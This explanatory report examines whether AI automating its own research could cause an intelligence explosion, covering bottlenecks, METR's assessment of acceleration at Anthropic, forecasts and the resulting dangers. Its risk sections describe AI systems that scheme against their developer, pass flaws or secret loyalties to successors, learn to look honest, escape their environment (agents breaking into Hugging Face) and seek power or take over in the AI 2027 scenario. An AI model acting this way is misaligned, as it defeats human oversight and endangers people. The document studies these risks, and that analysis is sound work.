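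In economics, the *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is high, the extra researchers can spend more time thinking and choose better experiments, so progress still speeds up. If it is low, most of them wait for chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their result depends on how large useful experiments must be. According to Chan and colleagues, the data suggest that a software-only explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

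More efficient software would not remove this bottleneck. If a new algorithm halves the computing power needed for training, a company can run twice as many experiments of the old size. But it can also train a flagship model that is effectively twice as large. If the experiments must double in size to remain informative, the company can run only as many as before.

Experiments may not have to grow like this. Researchers already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and AI researchers might find better ways to do so. But an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. The 2026 paper, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote with Cunningham, describes the pair's earlier findings as inconclusive.

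### Data

AI systems have learned mostly from internet text and from examples people have written. Chan and colleagues report that, after 2028, the internet will probably not provide new data fast enough to sustain even today's pace of progress. People may also be unable to write useful examples for a system that is better than they are.

Developers therefore have AI systems generate more of their own training material. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that an AI system can write many mathematics problems and keep only those whose answers are correct. The method works well when an answer is easier to check than to find. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam expects superhuman AI in fields where this is the case, and points to OpenAI's AI-generated proof resolving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about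 the equations of fluid flow.

Much of AI research can be checked in the same way, since an agent can change training code and measure whether the model improves, whereas biology often requires slow and expensive laboratory work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish between narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, and broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. An AI system might halve the cost of training its successor every month without getting any better at running a clinical trial.

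Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would make AI systems of the current kind good at tasks where the quality of their work cannot be rated automatically.

### Tasks that resist automation

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks, that a process can go only as fast as its slowest parts allow, also applies inside AI software. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55. A second tenfold improvement cuts it only to 50.5.

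Cunningham and colleagues call this a *growth spurt* and think spurts are likely, because AI will probably help with some parts of model training much more than others. Natural ceilings have a similar effect. If a piece of code already uses half a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient.

A task that cannot be automated this year may be automated next year. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) shows that progress could still become explosive if automation spreads quickly enough through both software and hardware research. Progress in each field can speed up research in the other. For example, suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.6 per cent and hardware research by 0.5 per cent, and that a 1 per cent improvement in hardware speeds up hardware research by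 0.6 per cent and software research by 0.5 per cent. Progress in either field would fade if the other stood still. But when both improve by 1 per cent, research in each speeds up by 1.1 per cent, which is enough for growth to accelerate.

This result describes what could happen if automation advanced fast enough. Chan and colleagues say that nobody has good data on which research tasks will remain hard to automate, or on how much those tasks would slow down the rest of the research.

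### Long training runs

Training a frontier model can take three months or more. In the accelerating example above, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, so about six doublings of that length would have to fit into a single training run.

A long training run limits how often developers can replace their AI researchers, but not how much better each replacement is. During a three-month run, the existing AI researchers could find enough improvements to make the next model several times better. But they would have to find them without that model's help, so the gains would compound less often than the growth equation assumes.

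Developers could get around this by repeatedly improving an existing model through post-training, which takes less time than training a new one. They could also use efficiency gains to shorten training runs instead of building more capable models. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how far either method can go.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

The condition r > 1 applies to full automation, which no company has reached. Cunningham and colleagues look for the point at which AI progress would keep accelerating with AI doing only part of the research, even if the number of human researchers and the stock of chips stopped growing. They multiply three numbers:

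return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of software efficiency on AI capability

Progress accelerates if the product of three numbers is above 1. Each number is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1 per cent change in another. One of them is r, the return to research. If AI did all the research and a shortage of chips did not hold it back, the other two would multiply to 1, and the condition would again be r > 1.

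In principle, r is easy to measure by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. But the published figures vary too much to give a clear answer. Estimates of efficiency growth range from about threefold to tenfold a year. Staff numbers at leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the total stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. If efficiency grows threefold and research effort 3.3-fold, efficiency doubles 1.6 times a year and effort 1.7 times, so r is about 0.9. If efficiency grows tenfold and effort 2.5-fold, r is about 2.5. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much computing power companies use to run AI researchers.

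Cunningham and colleagues make a rough calculation for the whole loop using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI capability from the research group Epoch AI. For acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that the gain has been about 9 per cent per point since coding agents arrived, or about 60 per cent of what is needed. But they say the gain per point has recently been rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

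Naam thinks the shortfall is much larger, and that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to keep improving very quickly, but argues that every step would still have diminishing returns even with full autonomy. Some of his evidence concerns the short research tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete reliably in mid-2026, which is more relevant to how close AI is to full automation than to what would happen afterwards.

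Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* makes an objection that would still apply after full automation. In the experiments it reviews, running more agents in parallel solved many problems faster but helped much less with harder ones, and the gains shrank quickly. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly predicts more repetition and waste as developers add agents and chips. Such diminishing returns would mean a low λ in the growth equation. If λ were 0.5, progress would accelerate only if β were below 0.5, which is less than half the value Chan and colleagues use.

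This is a serious challenge to the λ of 1.40 in the worked example. But Naam has to extrapolate to a million or a billion agents, and he acknowledges having fewer experiments than he would like. The experiments also use copies of today's models, whereas in a real loop the models would improve as well as multiply. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof may be a counterexample, since many people attribute it to a large swarm of agents.

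Luis Garicano and Alex Imas base their doubts on research spending. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, they find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it has cost more than the last. They also estimate an economic model and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

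That is evidence that β is above 0, but progress can still accelerate if λ is larger than β. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) also accepted that research has diminishing returns, but argued that the feedback from automation could overcome them. The rising cost of progress made mostly by people doesn't show whether automated research would accelerate, because people do not become cheaper to employ each time they improve the software.

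The stock of chips can also grow. Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic loop in which better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data to produce better AI. They consider it self-evident that this is already happening at individual AI companies, but they expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly than software improvements.

Faster AI progress might also take a long time to show up in economic growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) write that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they think annual growth of 4 to 5 per cent over the next 10 to 15 years is much more realistic than 10 per cent. Imas thus believes that a capabilities explosion has begun but doubts that an intelligence explosion is likely.

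Some of the dispute comes from different definitions of an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues would count ten years of AI progress in one year, even if progress then levelled off, whereas Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capability that reaches infinity in a finite time.

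## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

The most thorough outside assessment so far, from November 2026, found roughly two years of AI progress in one year at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's researchers still direct the work, and its AI systems mostly assist them. Chan and colleagues would call ten years of progress in one year an intelligence explosion, and nobody has yet measured that pace.

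### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. Its staff studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast by October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

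This estimate covers only well-specified tasks, whose answers are usually easy to check. The main public evidence for the estimate is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before.

METR gives the figure of 1.9 a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The researchers' overall judgement, which also draws on evidence they could not publish, is about 2, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

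When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. In the first case, some of the apparent acceleration would not be real.

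The estimate also depends on models that outsiders cannot test. Anthropic had already calculated an acceleration of 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could still fit a different story, in which Claude Mythos brought a single jump and the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.)

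METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. It guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, the other causes alone would have raised it by only about a fifth. METR thinks these other causes probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025.

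Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in April 2024, when the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast. That was roughly when developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. At the time, Claude wrote almost none of Anthropic's code. A new training method can therefore speed up the rise in scores about as much as AI assistance is now supposed to have done, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which of them is responsible.

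Most of the evidence that could settle the question is secret. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show others how to go faster. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement for the 80 per cent figure.

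METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it used free access to the company's models for data analysis. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic during or before the work and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's contribution. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

Even so, the outside review corrected one of the company's public claims. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the level at which its safety policy calls for a response. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic called it plausible in a private version of the same report that it had already passed that factor. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. It concluded that the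 public version "overall understates" the acceleration (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

A doubled pace does not show that the loop can sustain itself, because the ratio r could still be below 1. In that case, progress would speed up for a while and then fade. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop further progress over the next twelve months, but its view of bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it is not confident in this finding.

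### Anthropic's own tests

Anthropic published some of its internal measurements in June 2026, in *When AI builds itself*. By May, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was also adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

One of the company's tests gives each model the same task. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

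This is good evidence that the models have become much better at a common kind of engineering work, but it does not mean that Anthropic can train its large models 52 times as fast. As the company points out, the speed-up depends on how much the starting code can be improved, and engineers have usually removed the obvious waste from code that runs on thousands of expensive chips.

Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a researcher. In real research sessions from early 2026, it found 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. Each Claude model saw only the work up to that point and proposed what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whose choice was better. Mythos Preview beat the researcher 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025.

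The researcher had made a poor choice in all 129 of those cases, so the choices were unusually easy to improve on. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and there the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time. At these rates, a researcher would have to be making poor choices about two-thirds of the time before the model's suggestion was usually better. But researchers can ignore bad suggestions, so even a model whose suggestions are usually worse could prevent weeks of wasted work.

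In a longer experiment, Claude agents worked on how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing power, and designed every experiment themselves. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

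In September Anthropic reported that 26 per cent of its research work took place under only high-level supervision. That figure does not measure how much of the progress came from that work. If the other 74 per cent includes the decisions about what to train next, people still determine how fast the research moves.

Anthropic considers the main remaining human advantage to be research taste, which is judgement about which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. It argues that AI would speed up progress even without that judgement, because most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. But people still have to check the results, and human code review has already become a bottleneck at the company.

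### Longer tasks

METR also publishes the best-known measure of AI agents' ability to work alone, the *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025), and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

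In METR's original data from 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days (95 per cent confidence interval: 104 to 158 days). At the faster rate, the tasks AI systems can complete become about seven times as long each year, compared with a little over three times at the slower rate.

METR's measurements have become less precise as models have improved. The interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection and left METR little basis for setting an upper limit. According to METR's January 2026 update, people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR estimated the rest. By October 2026, several newer models, including GPT-5.5, had no published time horizon. The series is therefore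 of little use for studying the period in which METR thinks AI began to speed up Anthropic's research.

### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

Anthropic employees' estimates of their own productivity are much higher than METR's estimate of the company's progress. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 research staff, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. By October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the company's most capable internal model put the figure at about twelve times.

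METR treated the later answers, which came from informal Slack polls, as very weak evidence. It has good reason to distrust such estimates. In early 2025 it ran a trial in which it randomly chose whether open-source developers could use AI on each task. The developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but they took 19 per cent longer when they were allowed to use it.

The tools have improved a great deal since then, and METR wrote in February 2026 that developers probably work faster with them now. It tried to repeat the trial but could not determine how much faster, because it had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and because it could not reliably time people who were running several agents at once.

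Counting code avoids the problem of self-reports, but it creates another one. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has estimated what eight times as much code implies for a researcher's total output. (Kwa notes that some colleagues disagree.) In the simplest version,

research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of a researcher's time that went into coding before AI, and is unrelated to the β in the growth equation. If that share was half and AI helped only with coding, producing eight times as much code would multiply research output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

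Kwa shows that the overall speed-up hardly depends on how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work, such as thinking about results. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will spend less time on it once it becomes easy to write. They could then have produced eight times as much code only if AI made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive, which would also free many hours for other work. Their research output rises by a factor of 2.75. If code is a very good substitute, they will spend nearly all their time on it, so making each hour of coding about 4 times as productive is enough to explain the extra code, and research output rises by a factor of 3.07.

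The quality of the code matters more. AI systems may use more lines to do the same job, and they make it easy to write tools that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. In METR's early trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If we correct for a factor in the middle of that range and assume that AI helps less with the most important code, Kwa's estimate falls to about 2. Kwa's own central guess is about 2.5.

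Progress also requires computing power, which AI assistance does not directly increase. Kwa uses a rough formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which overall progress depends on researchers' output to the power 0.55 and on computing power to the power 0.45. If the stock of chips stays constant, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive make progress only about 1.8 times as fast. To double the pace of progress, they would have to be about 3.5 times as productive. Even if Anthropic's staff were twelve times as productive, progress would be a little less than four times as fast under this formula.

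The exponents are guesses, but the adjustment is in the right direction as long as research needs both people and chips. Eight times as much code is therefore compatible with METR's estimate of a doubling, and a company could automate most of its coding before its overall pace doubled. The twelvefold figure is harder to reconcile with that estimate because it implies nearly four times the progress, which is more than even METR's higher figure of 3. Employees may be overestimating their gains, as the developers in METR's early trial did.

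### What researchers and forecasters expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which models first become very good at coding and then take over more and more of the research. The interviewees disagreed about what happens next, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier companies.

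The sample may lean towards people who take the idea seriously. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and most did not take part. They found seven of the 25 participants through publications on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and another ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Company researchers see unreleased models, which may explain part of their disagreement with academics, but they also work for organisations that gain from high expectations of AI.

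The interviews took place before the acceleration that METR measured, and some forecasters were becoming more cautious around that time. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had, partly because its authors expected less help from AI along the way. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. If METR is right about Anthropic, these expectations were probably too low for at least that company.

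Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, argues in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) that AI systems could soon design, build and train more capable successors on their own. He forecasts that this will probably happen by the end of 2028. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Both companies know more about their own models than outsiders do, but a company's target is weak evidence that it will succeed on time.

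The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, gives an earlier date. He extrapolates that if the trends in Anthropic's internal data continue, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could almost fully automate it by the end of that year. It is uncertain whether they will continue, because METR is not confident that it would have noticed every bottleneck.

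## Which dangers would follow from rapid self-improvement?

Advanced AI could help terrorists, displace workers or escape human control even if it improved at a steady pace. Rapid self-improvement would make these dangers arrive sooner and leave people less time to prepare. Chan and colleagues describe three ways it could also make them worse: threats could develop faster than defences, people could lose track of the research, and a small lead could become a decisive one.

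Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write the underlying problem as a gap:

gap = what AI systems can do − what people can do to control them

The second quantity covers everything that developers, governments and technical safeguards can do to understand, monitor and interrupt an AI system. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that nobody can measure either quantity on a common scale. A widening gap can also still be safe if the safeguards started with enough margin. The formula is mainly useful as a reminder to ask, for each danger, whether protective work speeds up as much as the work that creates the danger.

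### When threats outrun defences

Chan and colleagues use viruses and vaccines to explain how AI could accelerate a threat more than the defence against it. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus copies itself and spreads once someone releases it, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and administer it to each recipient.

Suppose that designing a virus or a vaccine takes ten months, and that making and administering the vaccine takes another twelve. A hostile group releases a new virus every ten months, and defenders need 22 months to protect people against each one, so on average about two viruses are spreading without a vaccine. If AI makes all the design work ten times as fast, the group releases a new virus every month. The defenders then need only 13 months for each virus, but they are much worse off because about 13 are spreading without a vaccine.

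These numbers are invented and leave out the laboratory work of making a virus, which would also slow the attackers down. They apply only if the group can get the AI's help. Chan and colleagues warn that the mismatch would be worse if AI systems with advanced biological skills arrived before adequate safeguards against misuse. In computer security, where attack and defence both consist largely of software, the two sides could keep pace with each other.

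A faster pace would also make it harder to learn from experience. People often discover how a technology goes wrong while it is only moderately dangerous. Ord points out that larger jumps between successive AI models would remove this opportunity. In the earlier example of an accelerating loop, a company that released a model every three months would improve its software about 1.6-fold between releases at the start and about 14-fold by the end.

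### How a flaw could pass to later systems

As AI systems take over AI research, people have fewer chances to notice problems and may lose the expertise to fix them. People can use other AI systems to check the work, but Chan and colleagues consider doing this reliably an unsolved problem. They also report that recent generations of AI systems have become harder to oversee.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) shows how this might happen in a month-by-month scenario about an invented company called OpenBrain. By April 2027 in the story, people need several days to check what the company's Agent-3 model does in one. OpenBrain uses the older Agent-2 to help supervise Agent-3, and later relies on Agent-3 to oversee Agent-4, so each supervisor is less capable than the system it supervises. The newer models also reason in long lists of numbers that people cannot read. Kokotajlo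 and colleagues write that, as far as they knew, no leading company had built its main models this way, and that their story would be more optimistic if AI systems kept reasoning in plain English.

The flaw in these models comes from their training. OpenBrain can reward honesty only where it can check the answers, so elsewhere its training rewards answers that merely look honest. Researchers have seen much simpler versions of the problem. Bales and colleagues describe a system that learned to collect virtual apples while avoiding monsters. It also learned to pick up shields, and kept doing so where there were no monsters. Anyone who watched it only where there were monsters could not have spotted the mistake.

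A flaw can reach the next generation without any system intending it. In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 tries to make Agent-4 follow OpenBrain's rules but, much like the company's employees, fails because it cannot reliably tell success from failure. Agent-4, however, is willing to scheme against the company. In the darker of the scenario's two endings, the AI systems do all of the research and give each new generation their own goals, as co-author Eli Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Ord similarly warns that a single unaligned system could deliberately corrupt all its successors.

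A misaligned AI system would find it difficult to corrupt its successor deliberately. Bales and colleagues cite an argument by the legal scholar Peter Salib that an AI system might avoid creating a better successor because it might be unable to control the successor's goals. Alignment could be as hard for a misaligned system as it is for people. This is a good reason to doubt that the first system to try would succeed, but flaws could still be passed on by accident, since that does not require the older system to control anything.

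Speed makes both kinds of inheritance harder to stop. If a thorough audit takes three months and a new model appears every six months, auditors can find a flaw before the flawed model finishes building its successor. If a new model appears every two weeks, about six more generations will exist by the time the audit ends, and all of them may share the flaw. The company would then have to go back to a much older and weaker model while its competitors carried on.

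### Why a flawed system might seek power

Many writers fear that a misaligned system would try to gain power, because money, computing power and staying switched on help with almost any goal. In an example from Bales and colleagues, a system whose goal is to prove theorems could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers. A misaligned system might gain power through superhuman skill. Many copies of a less capable system could also be powerful together, or people might hand over control voluntarily, as an army might do with its drones.

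Critics reply that the goals developers train into AI systems are not a random sample of all possible goals, so a claim about most possible goals may not apply to them. The researcher Eric Drexler argues that developers can build advanced AI systems that do not pursue goals in the relevant sense. These are serious objections to the view that a catastrophe is likely by default. But they depend on developers knowing what their training produces, and people could lose that knowledge if AI systems did the training.

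The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 had already left the environment OpenAI intended for them. Chan and colleagues think that more capable systems might keep running outside their operators' computers and form networks that are hard to contain.

### When a small lead becomes decisive

Companies, states and branches of government can restrain one another only while none of them can think and act far more effectively than the rest. Rapid self-improvement could end that balance, because being a few months behind matters more when progress is faster.

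When self-improvement accelerates, a rival that stays the same number of months behind the leader falls further behind in quality. In the accelerating loop, software doubles in quality nine times in about 17 months. If a rival follows the same path two months behind, the leader's software is about 1.4 times as good as the rival's at the start and about seven times as good by the end. If the rival is seven months behind, the ratio grows from about 3 to more than 60.

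In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom used the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead large enough to let one project take control of the world. He argued that whether a project gains such a lead depends on how long the transition to superintelligence takes compared with how far apart the competitors are. If the transition takes days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before anyone else has started, but if it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. Bostrom thought either outcome was possible if the transition took about 17 months and rivals were two to seven months behind.

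Better software does not automatically bring military power. Chan and colleagues suggest cyberspace as one area where a state could turn a modest lead into a decisive one. In other areas, the leading state would have to convert its advantage into weapons, factories or political influence before its rival caught up. If progress levelled off, a rival seven months behind would have equally good software seven months later.

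That deadline would give the leader a reason to use its advantage before it disappeared, and a rival that expected to be defenceless in seven months a reason to strike first. In *AI 2027*, the US government asks the Pentagon to plan attacks on Chinese data centres, while hawks in Beijing urge action against Taiwan, whose factories make most of the chips for American AI. A rival might strike without being certain that an intelligence explosion was under way if it feared that waiting would be worse. Threats of retaliation might deter such a strike.

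### AI-enabled coups

The same imbalance could arise inside a country. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects are the most likely to attempt a coup, and that one could happen even in an established democracy.

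Anyone who seizes power today needs many other people to cooperate, and those people can refuse. The online summary of *AI-enabled coups* notes that even dictators rely on others to stay in power, since armed force requires personnel and a government needs civil servants. AI systems that did the same work could be loyal to a single leader, so a general who wanted to surround a parliament would no longer have to persuade any soldiers.

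A plotter might not need official command of the AI systems, because someone at an AI company could give a model a secret loyalty that goes undetected as the army and ministries adopt the model. According to Davidson and colleagues, senior officials could also gain exclusive access to AI with superhuman skill in weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and use it to build power until they could stage a coup.

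Some of this could happen without an intelligence explosion, since a loyal robot army would be dangerous at any pace of progress. But faster progress would widen the gap between the systems a company uses internally and those everyone else has, which would make exclusive access more valuable. If AI systems did the research, they could also pass a secret loyalty on to their successors, as they could any other flaw. Davidson and colleagues recommend buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, which would make it harder for anyone to control all of those systems through one hidden loyalty.

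### How *AI 2027* compares with events so far

*AI 2027* combines all three mechanisms in one scenario. China steals the AI model Agent-2 from OpenBrain, a fictional company, in February 2027. In March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3. They write code better than any person, but experiments and other bottlenecks limit the company's algorithmic progress to four times the rate without AI help. By September it reaches 50 times that rate, and superintelligence arrives in December.

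After warning signs that the AI systems are misaligned, a committee of officials and company leaders has to decide whether to slow down. In one ending, OpenBrain keeps racing. The systems spread through the company and the government, build robots that build more robots, and control almost everything by 2030. The United States and China agree to merge their AI systems' goals, unaware that both systems are misaligned. The systems then kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down and switches to a safer method of building AI, which happens to work. Lifland recalls that the team tried to write a good ending that did not depend on solving alignment in two or three months, but had trouble making one seem realistic.

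In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project checked its own scenario against events and found that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65 per cent of the forecast pace. By August 2026, it put the figure at roughly 70 to 90 per cent. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November after METR's assessment of Anthropic, that AI's contribution to the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect that, unless somebody deliberately slows progress, developers will probably build an AI system in 2027 that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI.

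That calculation is only as reliable as METR's assessment, which covers a single company. People outside the project have also moved towards its view. Forecasters at FutureSearch had expected slower progress because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. A year later, one of them described many of the scenario's specific predictions as "scarily close" to reality.

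The political predictions have been less accurate. In the story, China begins to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026, but AI Futures Project has seen no sign of that. OpenBrain leads its American rivals by three to nine months in the story, whereas the graders thought that the top American companies were only zero to two months apart. China's lag of about seven months is close to the predicted six, though.

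The record provides little evidence about the catastrophe, because the events that lead to it in the scenario are set in the future. The scenario was never presented as likely in every detail. Lifland recalls giving a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent to the particular goals that its AI systems develop. A scenario can forecast the speed of AI progress correctly and still be wrong about what the systems will do.

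### Losing influence without an explosion

People could also lose control slowly. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that incremental AI development could erode human influence over the systems that run society, without a sudden leap in capability or an openly hostile machine.

For example, a government that raises most of its revenue by taxing wages has a practical reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content. That reason weakens if employers gradually replace workers with AI systems, each only to save money, and the government comes to rely on taxes from AI companies. Citizens then lose some of their influence over the state, which may become less responsive to them even though everyone can still vote.

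*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. This assumption is weak because a decline lasting decades would give voters many opportunities to change course. Sienicki and Sienicki add that handing over authority becomes permanent disempowerment only if people lose every realistic way of taking it back. However, changing course becomes harder as a society grows more dependent on its AI systems. This danger could arise without an intelligence explosion, but an explosion would leave voters fewer elections in which to respond.

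### Reasons to expect less danger

Chan and colleagues acknowledge several reasons why the effects could be milder. One is that superhuman skill may come in narrow areas first, which would give society more time. In *AI 2027*, only nine months separate the first superhuman coder from superintelligence, and a longer interval would make the rest of the story much less likely. But narrow skills can be dangerous too, since a system could help someone design a virus without being good at diplomacy.

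Even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology very much, because scientific experiments, regulation and building supply chains for specialised materials all take time. These delays are a strong objection to the robot factories that *AI 2027* forecasts for 2028, and they would make it harder to turn a software lead into new weapons. They are less reassuring about persuasion or cyberattacks, which need little physical work. With vaccines, the danger arises because the physical work is slow.

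Rivals may also catch up. If several companies and countries have similar systems, none of them can easily dominate the others. American companies are close to one another in AI capabilities, which suggests that this check still works. But as these capabilities spread, more people can misuse them. Sharing the best systems widely would reduce the danger of a coup but could increase the danger from terrorists.

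AI can also speed up safety research, as Anthropic's experiment with agents working on AI supervision suggests. But safety research will keep up with capability research only if researchers can check its results about as easily as gains in capability, which is doubtful when a system may have learned to look honest.

Finally, a disaster would have to overcome several further barriers to cause human extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in many places and circumstances, and that some could adapt even after an unprecedented catastrophe. Evidence that AI could cause severe harm is therefore not evidence that it could kill everyone. But a successful coup or a war between nuclear powers would be bad enough to justify taking rapid self-improvement seriously, even without extinction.

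### Who would act, and which institutions would struggle?

The institutions under most strain would be those that rely on having months or years to respond.

| Threat | Who acts | What speed changes | Institution under strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered viruses | People misusing AI | Design gets faster, but making and administering vaccines speeds up much less | Public health agencies and vaccine makers |
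| Flaws passed to successors | AI systems doing AI research | Several new generations appear before an audit ends | Company safety teams and outside evaluators |
| AI takeover | Misaligned AI systems | People have less time to notice warning signs and stop deployment | Governments and military commands that rely on AI |
| Decisive strategic advantage | The leading state or company | A lead of a few months becomes a much larger gap in capability | Alliances and the balance of power |
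| First strike | A state that fears falling behind | Waiting looks more dangerous and leaves less time to negotiate | Diplomacy and arms control |
| AI-enabled coup | Heads of state, military officials or AI company leaders | Insiders' systems move further ahead of everyone else's | Courts, legislatures and armed forces |
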